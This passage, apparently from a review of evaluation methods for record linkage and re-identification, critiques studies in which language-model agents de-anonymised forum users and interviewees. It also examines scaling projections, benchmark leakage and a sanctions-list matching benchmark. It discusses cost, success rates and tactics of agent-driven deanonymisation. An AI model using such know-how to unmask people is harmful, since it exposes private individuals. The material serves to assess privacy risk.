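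The sample is too small to support a recall of 9% at 90% precision when one query in 10,000 has a match. That result would require at most about one wrong answer per million unmatchable queries. The test had 5,000 such queries, so a single wrong answer would have made FPIR 0.02%, about 200 times too high. The 9% must therefore come from a threshold at which the pipeline answered none of the 5,000, making the measured FPIR zero.

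When FPIR is zero, p cancels out of the formula, so recall levels off at about 9% however rare matches become. But a true FPIR of up to about 0.06% (the upper end of a 95% interval) is also compatible with seeing no wrong answers in 5,000 queries. At that rate, precision would be about 1.5%, not 90%. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has high variance when matches are rare, and say that reducing the variance would take many expensive reruns.

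Another of their findings casts doubt on the 9%. When they sorted all the queries by the similarity of the best candidate, those with a match ranked barely higher than they would in a random order. A recall of 9% would require about 450 matchable queries to score above every unmatchable one. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless the test used a different confidence score.

### Why accuracy falls as the pool grows

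*Web Scale on a Budget* (Meivar and Avidan, 2026) gives a simple model of how pool size affects image search. For each query, let x be the fraction of wrong records that score higher than the right one. The right record outranks N random wrong ones with probability (1 − x)^N. The value of x depends on the query, the method and the kind of records in the pool, but not on how many there are.

| Pool size | x = 1 in 100,000 | x = 1 in 10 million |
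|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 99.99% |
| 89,000 | 41% | 99% |
| 1 million | 0.005% | 90% |

These two queries give almost the same result in a test with 1,000 candidates, but in a pool of a million, one is easy to match and the other is nearly impossible.

In a real population, x varies widely. If it is spread evenly over several orders of magnitude, accuracy falls by the same number of points each time the pool grows tenfold, which gives a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Meivar and Avidan found roughly this pattern in their image data but don't consider it a universal law. Vareto and colleagues found a nearly straight line for face recognition from 1,000 to 64,000 people, according to the review of earlier work in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026). Larger pools contain better lookalikes, while the score of the true match stays about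 the same.

A larger pool also makes wrong answers more common for people who aren't in it. NIST explains that if a single wrong record exceeds the threshold with probability f, at least one of N does so with probability 1 − (1 − f)^N, or about N × f when that product is small. If the threshold stays the same, an FPIR of 2% with 1,000 candidates becomes 18% with 10,000 and 83% with 89,000. The formula assumes that the method compares the query with each record separately, so it is only a rough guide for the pipeline, in which a model picks from a shortlist.

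### Projections to a million and 100 million accounts

Lermen and colleagues measured the effect of pool size by drawing smaller pools from the 89,000 Hacker News accounts. They then extended straight lines to larger ones. These are the recalls at 90% precision:

| Pool size | Search and reasoning | Embedding search | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 68.3% | 47.6% | 20.7 |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 40.3% | 22.9 |
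| 30,000 | 59.0% | 35.1% | 23.9 |
| 89,000 | 55.2% | 26.6% | 28.6 |
| 1 million (projected) | 45.1% | 12.1% | 33.0 |
| 100 million (projected) | 27.4% | 0% | 27.4 |

The measured results are encouraging for the pipeline, which lost only 13 points as the pool grew 89-fold. The gain from adding reasoning to search grew from 21 points to 29, so even a comparison between two versions of the same system needs to state the pool size.

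The projections are much weaker, because each line is fitted to only six points, including pools of 10 and 100, and Lermen and colleagues give no margin of error. The results for these two pools are whole percentages (90% and 82% with reasoning) and may come from very few queries. A standard 95% prediction interval from the six points runs from about 38% to 52% at a million accounts, and from 18% to 37% at 100 million.

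Those intervals apply only if the straight line continues, which is the larger uncertainty. The line for embedding search reaches zero at about 7 million accounts, and recall can't be negative, so that line must bend somewhere. The line for reasoning may bend too. If its recall instead fell by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in accounts, at the rate seen between 10,000 and 89,000 accounts, it would be about 48% at a million and 36% at 100 million. Recall could also fall faster if most people's posts contain enough to single them out among 100,000 accounts but not among 100 million.

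For the split Reddit histories, Lermen and colleagues project that recall would fall from 67.3% at 10,000 candidates to about 35% at a million. The projection is based on only three pool sizes (100, 1,000 and 10,000), too few to show whether the trend is a straight line. They call the extrapolation coarse and warn of large margins of error.

The projections also assume that the added accounts resemble the original ones. A pool of 100 million people would include far more nurses and farmers than Hacker News does, and most of them would be easy to rule out as matches for a programmer's profile. This could make the real task easier than the projections suggest, though the search would also have to cover many more sites.

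### A scaling law for identification

*A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) offers a better-tested way to extrapolate. It starts with exact matching, where the attacker knows a few facts about a person, such as age and postcode, and looks for records that agree on all of them. If three people share these facts, the attacker has a one-in-three chance of picking the right one. Correctness is the average of these chances over everyone in the pool.

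As the pool grows, more people share the same facts and correctness falls. Rocher and colleagues model the sizes of these groups with a Pitman-Yor process, a flexible family of distributions with two parameters. Entropy measures how much information the facts carry on average, and tail complexity measures how far rare combinations stretch out the distribution. Correctness declines slowly when the tail is heavy, but when the tail is light it can stay high over a wide range of pool sizes and then collapse.

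Researchers can fit the same curve to other methods by measuring correctness at several small pool sizes. The theory doesn't guarantee this will work, so the team tested it on 476 correctness curves. Of these, 400 came from exact matching on census, survey, browser and synthetic data. Another 18 came from matching on a few known items, such as installed apps or purchases, and 58 came from machine-learning methods that identify people by faces, movements, contacts or writing.

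In one example, a method identifies 99% of people in a pool of 100 and 80% in a pool of 1,000. The scaling law predicts 21% in a pool of 10,000. Extending a straight line through the first two results, with pool size on a logarithmic scale, would give 61%, nearly three times as much.

The law's forecasts get worse with distance. The table gives their root-mean-square errors in percentage points. For comparison, the last column shows the error from guessing at random between zero and the last measured value for the machine-learning methods.

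| Increase in pool size | Exact matching | A few known items | Machine learning | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 5.1 | 3.6 | 10.2 | 19.1 |
| 100-fold | 12.2 | 10.4 | 18.3 | 25.4 |
| 1,000-fold | 29.0 | 32.6 | 23.4 | 28.7 |

A million accounts is about 11 times as many as 89,000, and 100 million is about 1,100 times as many. For a 1,100-fold extrapolation, even the scaling law does only a little better than a random guess. Lermen and colleagues' figure of 27% at 100 million should therefore carry almost no weight, while their figure for a million is a reasonable rough estimate.

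The law did worst on writing, which is the closest of these data sources to forum posts. In their supplement, Rocher and colleagues report an error of 10.8 points for a tenfold increase in pool size, against 13.0 for a random guess. For a 100-fold increase, the law did slightly worse than the guess. The writing data covered at most 500 authors, so the 100-fold forecasts started from a pool of five. Other curves did even worse on writing, though on faces a curve that is quadratic in the logarithm of pool size was nearly as accurate as the law for a tenfold increase.

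The law can't be applied directly to recall at 90% precision, because it assumes that every target is in the pool and that the method always guesses. Lermen and colleagues could instead report how often the pipeline ranks the right account first at each pool size, and fit the law to that. This fit would still leave out the effect of the matchable share.

Rocher and colleagues' most useful finding for comparing methods is that those with similar results in a small test can perform very differently in larger pools. Among 100 people, one face-recognition system, one method based on writing style and one based on phone contacts were about equally accurate. The last two lost accuracy quickly once the pool exceeded 100 to 1,000 people. The law forecasts that the face-recognition system would still identify 62% of people from a single photograph among the world's 7.53 billion. That pool is 7,500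 times larger than the million faces in the data, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the contrast between the methods is probably real.

### How two methods can swap places

Suppose method A compares a fixed list of attributes and does moderately well for everyone. For each person, one stranger in 20,000 scores higher than the right record. Method B reads free text. For 60% of people it finds something highly distinctive, such as the name of a small employer, and only one stranger in 100 million scores higher. For the other 40% it finds nothing useful, and one stranger in 100 scores higher. Meivar and Avidan's formula gives the share of people for whom each method ranks the right record first:

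| Pool size | Method A | Method B | B minus A in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 60% | −35 |
| 10,000 | 61% | 60% | −1 |
| 100,000 | 1% | 60% | +59 |
| 1 million | 0% | 59% | +59 |

If A is the baseline and B is the agent, the agent would do worse than the baseline in a test on 1,000 people and much better in a test on 100,000. It could equally be the other way round, with the agent ahead in the small test and behind in the large one.

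A larger pool doesn't always change how methods rank. Meivar and Avidan compared five image models on a random sample of 5 million images and on the full 100 million, and the models ranked the same on both. But the best model's lead over the second, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.019 on the sample and 0.043 on the full set, so testing only on the sample would have understated the lead by more than half.

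A lower matchable share can also change which method ranks higher, even if the pool size stays the same. Suppose the method from the first table, with a TPR of 0.50, an FMR of 0.05 and an FPIR of 0.02, is compared with a more cautious method that has a TPR of 0.30, an FMR of 0.02 and an FPIR of 0.001. When every query has a match, both exceed 90% precision, and the first method has 20 points more recall. When one query in ten has a match, the cautious method still has 91% precision, but the first method falls to 68% and must raise its threshold to get back to 90%. If it loses more than two-fifths of its correct matches by doing so, its recall drops below 0.30 and it becomes the worse method at 90% precision.

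Raising the required precision has a similar effect. On LinkedIn, low and high reasoning effort did about equally well at 90% precision, but high effort did better at 99%. Someone weighing cost would reasonably pick low effort if they needed 90% precision and high effort if they needed 99%.

Any report of uplift in record linkage therefore needs to state the pool size, the share of targets that have a match in the pool, and the precision. GPT-5's 19-point lead on the Netflix ratings, for example, was measured on pools of 1,000 users that always contained the target. Ko and colleagues could repeat the comparison on pools of 10,000 and 100,000 users, with some targets removed from the pools, to see whether the lead holds.

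## Agents searching the open web: results without a classical counterpart

In every test described so far, the researchers supplied the pool of candidates. Someone trying to identify the owner of an anonymous account usually has to search the open web, where almost anyone could be the right person and the right person may have left no trace. Several teams have given language agents this task, and the agents have named real people at a cost of at most a few dollars per person. No team ran an older method on the same task, so the results don't show how much agents add to what people could already do.

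### Who the agents identified

Lermen and colleagues tested a web-searching agent on three groups of people whose names the researchers already knew. A language model summarised each person's posts and removed direct identifiers, and the agent had to identify the person. The team also tested the agent on transcripts of Anthropic's interviews with scientists about their use of AI, which Anthropic had published in December 2025 with some details redacted.

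| Group | People | Right | Wrong | No answer | How the team knew the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 25 | 86 | LinkedIn link in the user's public biography |
| Academics on Reddit | 25 | 13 | 5 | 7 | Real name in the username |
| Job-seekers on Reddit | 36 | 9 | 1 | 26 | LinkedIn link posted for a CV review |
| Interviewed scientists | 33 | 9 | 2 | 22 | The team's own judgment |

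The Hacker News counts add up to 337, so one person is missing. When the agent named a Hacker News user, it was right 90% of the time. For the academics, it was right 72% of the time, but with only 18 answers the true precision could be from about 49% to 88%. Each profile cost $1 to $4 to process, so each correct name on Hacker News cost $1.50 to $6.

In an earlier study of the interviews, *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used a language model to identify 24 scientists, out of the 125 interviewed, who seemed to discuss published work. An agent then found the work in six cases. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. Lermen and colleagues overstate this result by describing it as six identities. Some of the works were theses, which have a single author, but finding a paper with five authors only narrows the search to five people.

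Ko and colleagues, in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, also identified six participants in the same interviews. They tried an agent on the search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006 with ID numbers in place of names. It identified 10 people from 40 of these histories, and one person from 30 ChatGPT conversations.

### Counts that don't make a rate

Lermen and colleagues say that their agent found 50% more matches among the scientists than Li did. But they tried 33 interviews and Li tried 24, so the success rates per attempt are nearly the same, at 27% and 25%. As shares of all 125 scientists, the matches come to 7% and 5%. None of the three teams revealed whom it had identified, so nobody can tell whether they found largely the same people. If they did, the three studies together provide little more evidence than one of them would alone.

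Ko and colleagues chose the 40 AOL histories because they looked informative, so 10 out of 40 doesn't estimate the share of AOL users whom an agent could identify. They report choosing from about 1.6 million histories with more than 200 searches each. That figure isn't a usable denominator either, because it can't be a number of people. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) reports that the release covered only somewhat more than half a million customers.

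The chat result is harder still to express as a rate. The 30 conversations came from a research group of at most 12 people, and the agent could read them all together. One success may therefore mean one person in 12, or one in three if only three people wrote the conversations. Ko and colleagues say their case studies can establish that such linkage occurs, but not how often.

They could check the chat result because they knew who belonged to the group, but for the AOL users and the scientists, the experimenters had to judge whether a match was convincing. Li compared each transcript with the publication and rejected one of the model's seven highest-rated matches. Lermen and colleagues rejected two of eleven. These checks would catch a clear contradiction, but they are less likely to catch a false match to a colleague from the same laboratory who fits the transcript equally well.

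*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), a larger study of the interviews, tried to replace personal judgment with repeated searches. Wen and Li ran an agent on all 1,250 transcripts that Anthropic had published, which also cover other professions. In the first runs, the agent named a person for 72 transcripts. Wen and Li then repeated the search up to four times and kept a name only if it came up at least three times. Of the 72 names, 42 passed. Another search method added one more, for a total of 43, or 3.4% of the transcripts.

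Repeating a run filters out lucky guesses but not mistakes the agent makes every time. For example, if a doctoral student describes a project and the agent always names the better-known supervisor, the wrong name passes the repetition test. The 30 names that failed the test are more informative, because most came from first runs in which the model had expressed high confidence. The agent's precision on accounts whose owners want to stay anonymous could also be well below the 90% measured on Hacker News.

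### A test with known identities

Wen and Li also built a test in which they knew the correct identities. They used 822 people who had introduced themselves on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where people answer questions about their lives and work. A language model read web pages these people had linked to and wrote an invented interview for each of them, in the style of Anthropic's interviews, without naming them. Wen and Li then tried to identify the people with 15 combinations of model and settings. The best five named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews.

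This study partly separates the agent's contribution from the search engine's, which Lermen and colleagues said they couldn't do. Every agent with web access used the same search service and could run at most ten searches. Raising the reasoning effort of GPT-5 Mini increased its success rate from 24.8% to 38.7%, a gain that can't be due to a better search engine.

The agents failed mainly because their searches didn't return the right name. Even the best agent's searches returned it for only 53% of the interviews. When the name did appear, the agents answered correctly 91% of the time. A person reading the same results would probably spot the name too, so an agent's advantage over a person would have to come from choosing better searches or working faster.

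The scoring was generous. An agent succeeded if any name it suggested was right, and some agents suggested several. The scoring program also accepted any name with a Jaro-Winkler similarity of at least 0.80 to the right one. "Michael Smith" and "Michael Brown" score 0.85, so a wrong person with the right first name can count as a success. This probably happened rarely, but a stricter threshold would rule it out.

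The names that the models gave with high confidence better show what an attacker could rely on. For the six strongest agents, 89% to 97% of these names were correct. Kimi K3, a model with downloadable weights, gave a high-confidence name for 39% of the interviews.

Agents named nearly half of the people in the invented interviews but only 3.4% of those in the real ones, and several differences may explain the gap. Wen and Li used a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, on the real transcripts. The people in the invented interviews had all chosen to introduce themselves in public and had web pages. The invented interviews may also contain more clues than real ones do. Wen and Li write that they put realism ahead of including every detail, but their printed instructions call for as many details as possible. People asked to tell the two kinds of interview apart did no better than chance, which shows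 that the style is convincing, but the amount of identifying detail could still be unrealistic.

### When the answer is already on the web

An agent that can search the web may find the correct answers used to score it. Lermen and colleagues knew who the Hacker News users were because their public biographies linked to LinkedIn. If the agent worked out which account a summary described, it could open the biography and follow the link. A truly anonymous account has no such link, so a name obtained this way is leakage. The Reddit tests had the same weakness, since the academics' usernames revealed their names and the job-seekers had posted their LinkedIn addresses on the forum.

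Lermen and colleagues don't report blocking such pages in these experiments or checking whether the agent had opened them. Two facts suggest that leakage wasn't the main cause of success. The agent received a summary without usernames or links, which made the account harder to find. It also named only 25% of the job-seekers, although their answers were just as public. This evidence is indirect, and checking the agent's logs would settle the question.

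Suppose the logs recorded that the agent had opened the biography in 40 of its 226 successes. It might have identified some of those 40 people without it, so the success rate without leakage would lie between 55% (186 out of 338) and the reported 67%. If the agent had opened the biography in 150 of its successes, the lower limit would be 22%.

Research on other web-enabled tests shows that this is a practical problem. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, examined every page that an agent retrieved while it answered questions from six medical benchmarks. They distinguish three kinds of leakage:

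- The search results point to the benchmark itself, for example to a site that hosts the dataset.
- A page contains the question or the text from which somebody wrote it, but not the answer.
- A page contains both the question and the answer.

The agent found pages with both question and answer for about 1% of the questions in one benchmark and nearly a quarter of those in another, MedMCQA. When it found the answer to a MedMCQA question, it was right 97.5% of the time, compared with 84.4% when the search results only pointed to the benchmark. This comparison is fair only if the two sets of questions were equally hard. Overall, leakage raised scores by up to 4%. In a smaller check, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions.

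The 4% inflation comes from tests in which most answers were not available to find, so it may understate the inflation in the Hacker News test. There, every answer had been on the person's own profile page, because the team chose people on that basis.

Wen and Li removed all search results from r/IAmA before the agents could see them, but they don't say whether they also removed the web pages from which the language model had written the interviews. An interviewee's own website is fair evidence in a real attack, but an interview written from that website probably matches it more closely than the person's spontaneous answers would. This resembles the second kind of leakage in the list above.

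A clearer example comes from their run on the real interviews, where the agent found Anthropic's published dataset instead of a person in 60 of the 124 cases in which it was highly confident. This did not harm the test, because the dataset contains no names, but it shows how readily an agent finds the source of a text.

Blocking a list of websites isn't enough to prevent leaks, because copies of the answers turn up on forums and study sites. Wang and colleagues had a language model read each retrieved page, and on a hand-labelled set this caught 83% of the leaked answers with no false alarms. For re-identification, a program would catch most leaks with a simpler check, searching every page the agent opened for the person's username and real name together.

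Researchers can also use logs to detect ability that doesn't show in the final answers. When Wen and Li instructed the models not to identify anyone, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave no correct names, but the right name had appeared in its search results for 62% of the interviews.

### Fame and old news

Newspapers may also have published the answer already. In 2006, *The New York Times* tracked down one of the AOL users from the released searches (Tudor, Cornish and Spicer, 2013, *Intruder Testing on the 2011 UK Census*). An agent given the same search history 20 years later could find the article, or the story could be in the model's training data. Ko and colleagues excluded histories in which people had searched for their own names, which would remove some of the well-known cases, but they don't describe checking whether journalists or bloggers had already named any of the 10 people. One could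 check this in minutes by searching for each name together with "AOL".

Press coverage is leakage only when it reports who is behind the records in the test. In an earlier British test that Tudor and colleagues describe, students matched an offender in anonymised reoffending data to someone named on a local news website. A real attacker could have read the same report, so it was fair evidence.

Another problem is that a model may recognise a well-known person without searching. Wen and Li ran four models with and without web access. Three of them named the right person in 15% to 28% of the interviews from memory alone. With web access, Kimi K3 often included the right name in its first search. An attacker can exploit this knowledge too, so it is a real capability, but we can infer little from it about the risk to a nurse or an accountant about whom nobody has written.

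Being a public figure doesn't always make identification easier. Across all the models, agents confidently and correctly named about half of the professors but only 6% of the actors. According to Wen and Li, this is because a professor's university, field and publications together single out one person, whereas a large cast shares a film credit. A single success rate for "people on the web" therefore hides large differences between groups, and a study's result depends heavily on whom the researchers include.

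### The record of earlier attacks

Past re-identification attacks might supply the missing baseline. El Emam and colleagues searched the literature up to October 2010 and found 14 studies that had re-identified people rather than estimating the risk. On average, the attackers re-identified 26% of the records, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5% to 48%. For attacks on health data, the average was 34%, with an interval from 0% to 74%.

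Most of these attacks were small, and only two of the 14 used data de-identified to an existing standard. Of those two, the one on health data succeeded for 0.013% of the records, or about one in 7,700. El Emam and colleagues warned of publication bias, since attackers tend to avoid well-protected data and failed attacks are less likely to be published. They concluded that the evidence was too weak to show whether de-identification works. In *Correction*, El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2015) disclosed their commercial interest in the subject, as the lead author had founded the company Privacy Analytics and all four authors did consulting work on de-identification.

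Past attacks provide almost no evidence about prose. A later review, *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, cites the same six attacks on health data and notes that none of them involved clinical text. We can't use an average from attacks on tables to estimate how many interviewees a determined person could have identified before agents existed.

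The recent studies also share some weaknesses with the older ones. One is publication bias, since a team whose agent identified nobody in a hundred transcripts would have had little to publish. Another is that the interviews were not strongly protected. Anthropic told Li that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

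### A skilled person with a search engine

On the open web, the 2008 algorithm has no list of candidates to score. The right comparison for an agent is therefore a skilled person with a search engine and a fixed amount of time.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, has used a version of this idea, the "motivated intruder" test, since 2012. It recommended the test after a court case over abortion statistics, in which the Department of Health had withheld small numbers but couldn't show that anyone might identify the individuals in practice. The intruder starts without prior knowledge and takes all reasonable steps to identify someone. According to the law firm Boyes Turner, the ICO assumes that the intruder is reasonably competent, has resources such as the internet, and uses investigative techniques such as asking people who know the individual,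 but has no specialist hacking skills.

The UK's Office for National Statistics ran such a test before it published detailed tables from the 2011 census. Tudor and colleagues report that 18 people from the office each spent about three and a half hours with tables for an area of their choice and a second laptop with unrestricted web access. They could spend up to £50 on paid websites. They claimed more than 50 times to have identified someone, and stated how confident they were in each claim.

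| Stated confidence | Claims that were correct |
|---|---|
| 80% or more | 47% |
| 60% to 79% | 67% |
| 40% to 59% | 38% |
| 20% to 39% | 11% |
| Below 20% | None |

Even the claims people felt certain about were wrong more often than right, though each row contains few claims. The office had swapped some households between areas to protect the tables, so a person who seemed to stand out might live elsewhere. All but one of the claims concerned somebody the intruder already knew, often a relative. Only one claim began with information from the internet, and it was wrong.

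These percentages can't serve as a baseline for agents because a census table gives a few broad categories for each person, while an interview may describe an unusual project in detail. The design is still worth copying because it fixed the time and resources and then checked each claim against the original census forms.

An evaluator could give people the same profiles that the agent received, with the same pages blocked. The ICO's "reasonably competent" intruder would be too weak a baseline, since a serious attacker can hire an investigator. The people should also get search results without answers written by language models, which many search engines now include. With 50 of the 338 Hacker News profiles, the evaluator could estimate the human success rate to within about 13 percentage points, which would be enough to detect a large difference from the agent's 67%.

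The human test would also measure how much labour the agent saves, which may be the larger effect. Lermen and colleagues write that their agent does in minutes what could take a dedicated investigator hours, but they did not time an investigator. If an investigator cost $50 an hour and found as many people as the agent does, the 338 profiles would cost about $50,700 at three hours each, or 37 to 150 times the agent's cost. At 20 minutes each, they would cost about $5,600, or 4 to 17 times the agent's cost.

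The difference matters in law as well as in evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Under UK data-protection law, information is anonymous only if nobody is reasonably likely to use the available means to identify the person, which depends partly on cost and time. The ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* advises organisations to give an identification method more weight as it becomes cheaper and more feasible. (The ICO is reviewing this guidance after a change in the law in June 2025.) A transcript that counted as anonymous when an investigator needed a day to identify its speaker may no longer count as anonymous when an agent can do it for $4, even if the agent is no more accurate.

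## Sanctions lists and political names: language models against existing matching software

Software has matched sanctions lists for years, and analysts have checked much of its work. On the open web, there was no older method to compare the agents with. The United Nations, the United States, the European Union and many other authorities publish lists of people and companies that banks must check their customers against. The lists overlap, but the same person can appear on them under different spellings, aliases and alphabets. OpenSanctions, an organisation that merges the lists into one database, must therefore constantly decide whether two entries describe the same person or company.

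*OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) turned those decisions into a test with 755,540 labelled pairs of records from 293 sources. GPT-4o reached an F1 of 99.0%, compared with 91.3% for a matcher that OpenSanctions had used in production. The models classified each pair as a match or not, without tools or further steps, so the result doesn't measure how well agents link records.

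### How the matcher scores a pair

The matcher is a logistic regression, a statistical model that learned from labelled pairs, although Smith and colleagues call it "rule-based". It computes 18 features of a pair, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. OpenSanctions' *Matching algorithms JSON* lists the weights, including 0.91 for an identical name, 0.87 for an identical date of birth, −0.51 for different birth years and −0.23 for different countries.

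These weights add up much as Fellegi and Sunter's do, but the regression fits them all together, so it can account for features that overlap. A matching first name has a weight of −0.10, probably because the features for the whole name already include it.

The matcher has a feature for matching ID numbers but none for conflicting ID numbers or for the father's name. Smith and colleagues give the example of two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons who have the same name but different fathers and different national ID numbers. The matcher gave them a score of 0.98. A language model can notice both conflicts, but a logistic regression with two more features could too.

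### Why the matcher says yes so often

Turning the matcher's scores into decisions requires a threshold. Smith and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.15 using 2,000 pairs and tested it on another 8,000. The last column below is calculated from their results and the 23.1% of pairs that don't match.

| Method | F1 | Precision | Recall | Non-matches wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer yes | 87.0% | 76.9% | 100% | 100% |
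| OpenSanctions' matcher | 91.3% | 84.5% | 99.4% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.5% | 99.1% | 92.1% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.1% | 4% |

A program that answers yes to every pair gets an F1 score of 87.0%, because 76.9% of the pairs match. The methods' F1 scores therefore all fall in a narrow range near the top of the scale, even though the matcher accepts 61% of the non-matches and GPT-4o accepts 4%.

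Smith and colleagues explain the low threshold by noting that, in screening, missing a sanctioned person is worse than raising a false alarm. Maximizing F1 would lead to a low threshold anyway. F1 equals twice the number of correct links, divided by the number of links made plus the number of true matches. Linking one more pair that matches with probability q adds 2q to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 whenever q is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 91%, linking any pair with a better than 46% chance of matching therefore raises F1 on average. When three-quarters of all pairs match, even a fairly doubtful pair can have that high a chance.

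OpenSanctions recommends much higher thresholds. Its *Tuning the matching algorithm* gives a default of 0.7 and suggests 0.8 or 0.85 for users who want few false alarms. Its *Frequently asked questions* puts the plausible range for one of its later matchers at about 0.6 to 0.85. The test pairs also come from merging lists, where false matches matter more than missed ones, the reverse of customer screening. *How we deduplicate companies and people across data sources* (2021) names precision as a goal and describes OpenSanctions' appetite for incorrect matches as "extremely limited".

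The 84.5% precision thus results from how the researchers set the threshold, and somebody using the matcher to merge lists would choose a stricter one. It would be more useful to raise the threshold until the matcher's precision equalled GPT-4o's 98.8%, and then compare recall. The matcher's recall would still be lower, probably by a wide margin. If 0.15 gives the best F1, no other threshold would bring the matcher's F1 close to 99%.

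### Pairs that software merged automatically

Smith and colleagues report that 33.6% of the pairs are positive by construction, because software merged the records automatically. They argue that these pairs inflate all methods' scores uniformly. That is true of the ratio between error rates but not of F1.

If every method gets all these pairs right, removing them takes away correct answers but no mistakes, so scores fall most for the methods that make the most mistakes.

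| Method | F1 on all pairs | F1 without the automatic merges |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer yes | 87% | 79% |
| OpenSanctions' matcher | 91% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 98% |

GPT-4o's lead over the matcher grows from 7.6 points to about 12.6. The matcher still makes nine times as many errors as GPT-4o, but errors now make up 22% of the matcher's answers instead of 15%. The automatic merges therefore make the language models' advantage look smaller than it is.

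The assumption that every method gets these pairs right is safe for the matcher, which misses fewer than one true match in 150, but less safe for Claude Opus 4.5, which misses one in 13. If all of Claude's misses were among the automatic merges, its F1 on the remaining pairs would be about 99% instead of 92%, level with GPT-4o's. Scoring the two groups of pairs separately would show where the misses are.

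The automatic merges also affect what the labels mean. OpenSanctions' *Matcher training data* describes 760,000 "manual judgements", but a reply in the forum thread *How to deduplicate custom datasets with the default OpenSanctions dataset?* describes a first step in which the user chooses which pairs to merge automatically and which to check. Some other labels may follow from earlier decisions. The documentation of *nomenklatura*, which contains the matcher, says that once someone has decided that A differs from B and that B is the same as C, nobody needs to compare A and C. One wrong decision can thus produce several wrong labels. Such errors matter little for a matcher that errs on 15% of pairs, but GPT-4o disagrees with the labels on only 1.6%, and mistakes in the labels could account for a fair share of those disagreements.

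### Pairs that the software had already selected

Analysts reviewed pairs selected by OpenSanctions' software rather than random pairs. In 2021, the database had 130,000 entries, which make about 8.5 billion pairs, so the software first used blocking to find records with similar names or other shared details. Analysts then saw the candidate pairs in ranked order, with the two records side by side, and sometimes researched them further on the web. They judged 31,000 of the first 34,600 pairs to be matches, so the ranking put likely matches first.

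This selection biases the test against the existing software. Analysts see a pair of records from different people only if the software rates the records as similar, so the test includes the non-matches that the software wrongly flags but omits the millions that it correctly rejects.

Suppose the matcher and a language model are equally accurate. Among 100,000 non-matching pairs, each wrongly accepts 4,000, and their mistakes are unrelated. Analysts see only the 6,500 pairs that the matcher scores highest. On a test of these pairs, the matcher wrongly accepts 62%, because they include all 4,000 of its mistakes, while the language model wrongly accepts 4%, or 260. These rates are almost exactly those in the real test, even though the two methods are equally accurate on the full 100,000.

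That is the extreme case, in which the matcher under test also picks the pairs. The real process was probably less one-sided, because the blocking index, which compares fragments of names and allows for spelling variants, is a separate program from the logistic regression. But *nomenklatura* generates its candidates with the index and a further comparison step, and Smith and colleagues say that the matcher assists the analysts. The matcher's scores may therefore have influenced which pairs the analysts saw, at least in later years.

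Selection also helps the matcher in one respect, because the test omits true matches that it never proposed. Its recall of 99.4% and GPT-4o's 99.1% are therefore measured only on true matches that the matcher had proposed.

The comparison is sound for someone who already runs the software and wants a second opinion on its candidates, because they will face the same kind of pairs as the test contains. Finding out whether language models link records better than statistical methods requires pairs that neither method has selected. The researchers could search the same lists in a second way, for instance with embeddings, and ask analysts to label a random sample of the candidates from each search.

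### What the matcher learned, and what has replaced it

Some of the benchmark's test pairs were probably in the matcher's training data. OpenSanctions (2022) trained its model on 160,000 of its own analysts' judgements, which it published, and the benchmark draws on the same growing collection. The overlap can hardly have given the matcher an unfair advantage, because a model with 18 weights can't memorise 160,000 pairs.

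The language models could have benefited more, because the labelled pairs and merged profiles may have been in their training data. The pairs have been public since 2022, and OpenSanctions also publishes the profiles. A model may also have learned from other text that two spellings belong to the same minister. That knowledge is useful for screening politicians, but it wouldn't help to link the records of two unknown people. To estimate these effects, the researchers could test the models on pairs that analysts labelled after the models' training ended, and on people who have no Wikipedia article.

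The matcher was also out of date. OpenSanctions released a successor in 2023 but kept the old model as the default "for compatibility reasons" (*Announcing the logic-v1 scoring mechanism*, 2023). It now lists the old model as deprecated. Its best matcher since December 2025 has been logic-v2, released that September, some months before the benchmark. Smith and colleagues call their baseline "legacy" in one place but elsewhere describe it as currently in use.

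The newer matcher, logic-v2, is meant to reduce false matches, the old one's main weakness. OpenSanctions' *Rosetta, not Roulette* (2025) gives the invented example of Sparkles Business Corporation and Sporks Business Corporation, whose names are 89% similar letter by letter. The new matcher treats "Business Corporation" as generic and compares only "Sparkles" with "Sporks", which are 50% similar. It also uses a list of 1.16 million spellings of personal names across many scripts. OpenSanctions gives no F1 for it, but expects it to be much better, though "not revolutionary". One of the benchmark's four authors works at OpenSanctions, so adding logic-v2 to the comparison should be easy.

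A researcher with 755,540 labelled pairs could also train a stronger baseline. The simplest would be the logistic regression refitted on recent pairs, with added features for conflicting ID numbers and fathers' names. The strongest would probably be a small language model fine-tuned on 100,000 or more of the pairs, since such models are already an established method for irregular text. The 7.6-point margin was measured against a superseded matcher, and we don't know how much of it would remain against either baseline.

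### Newer models are not always better

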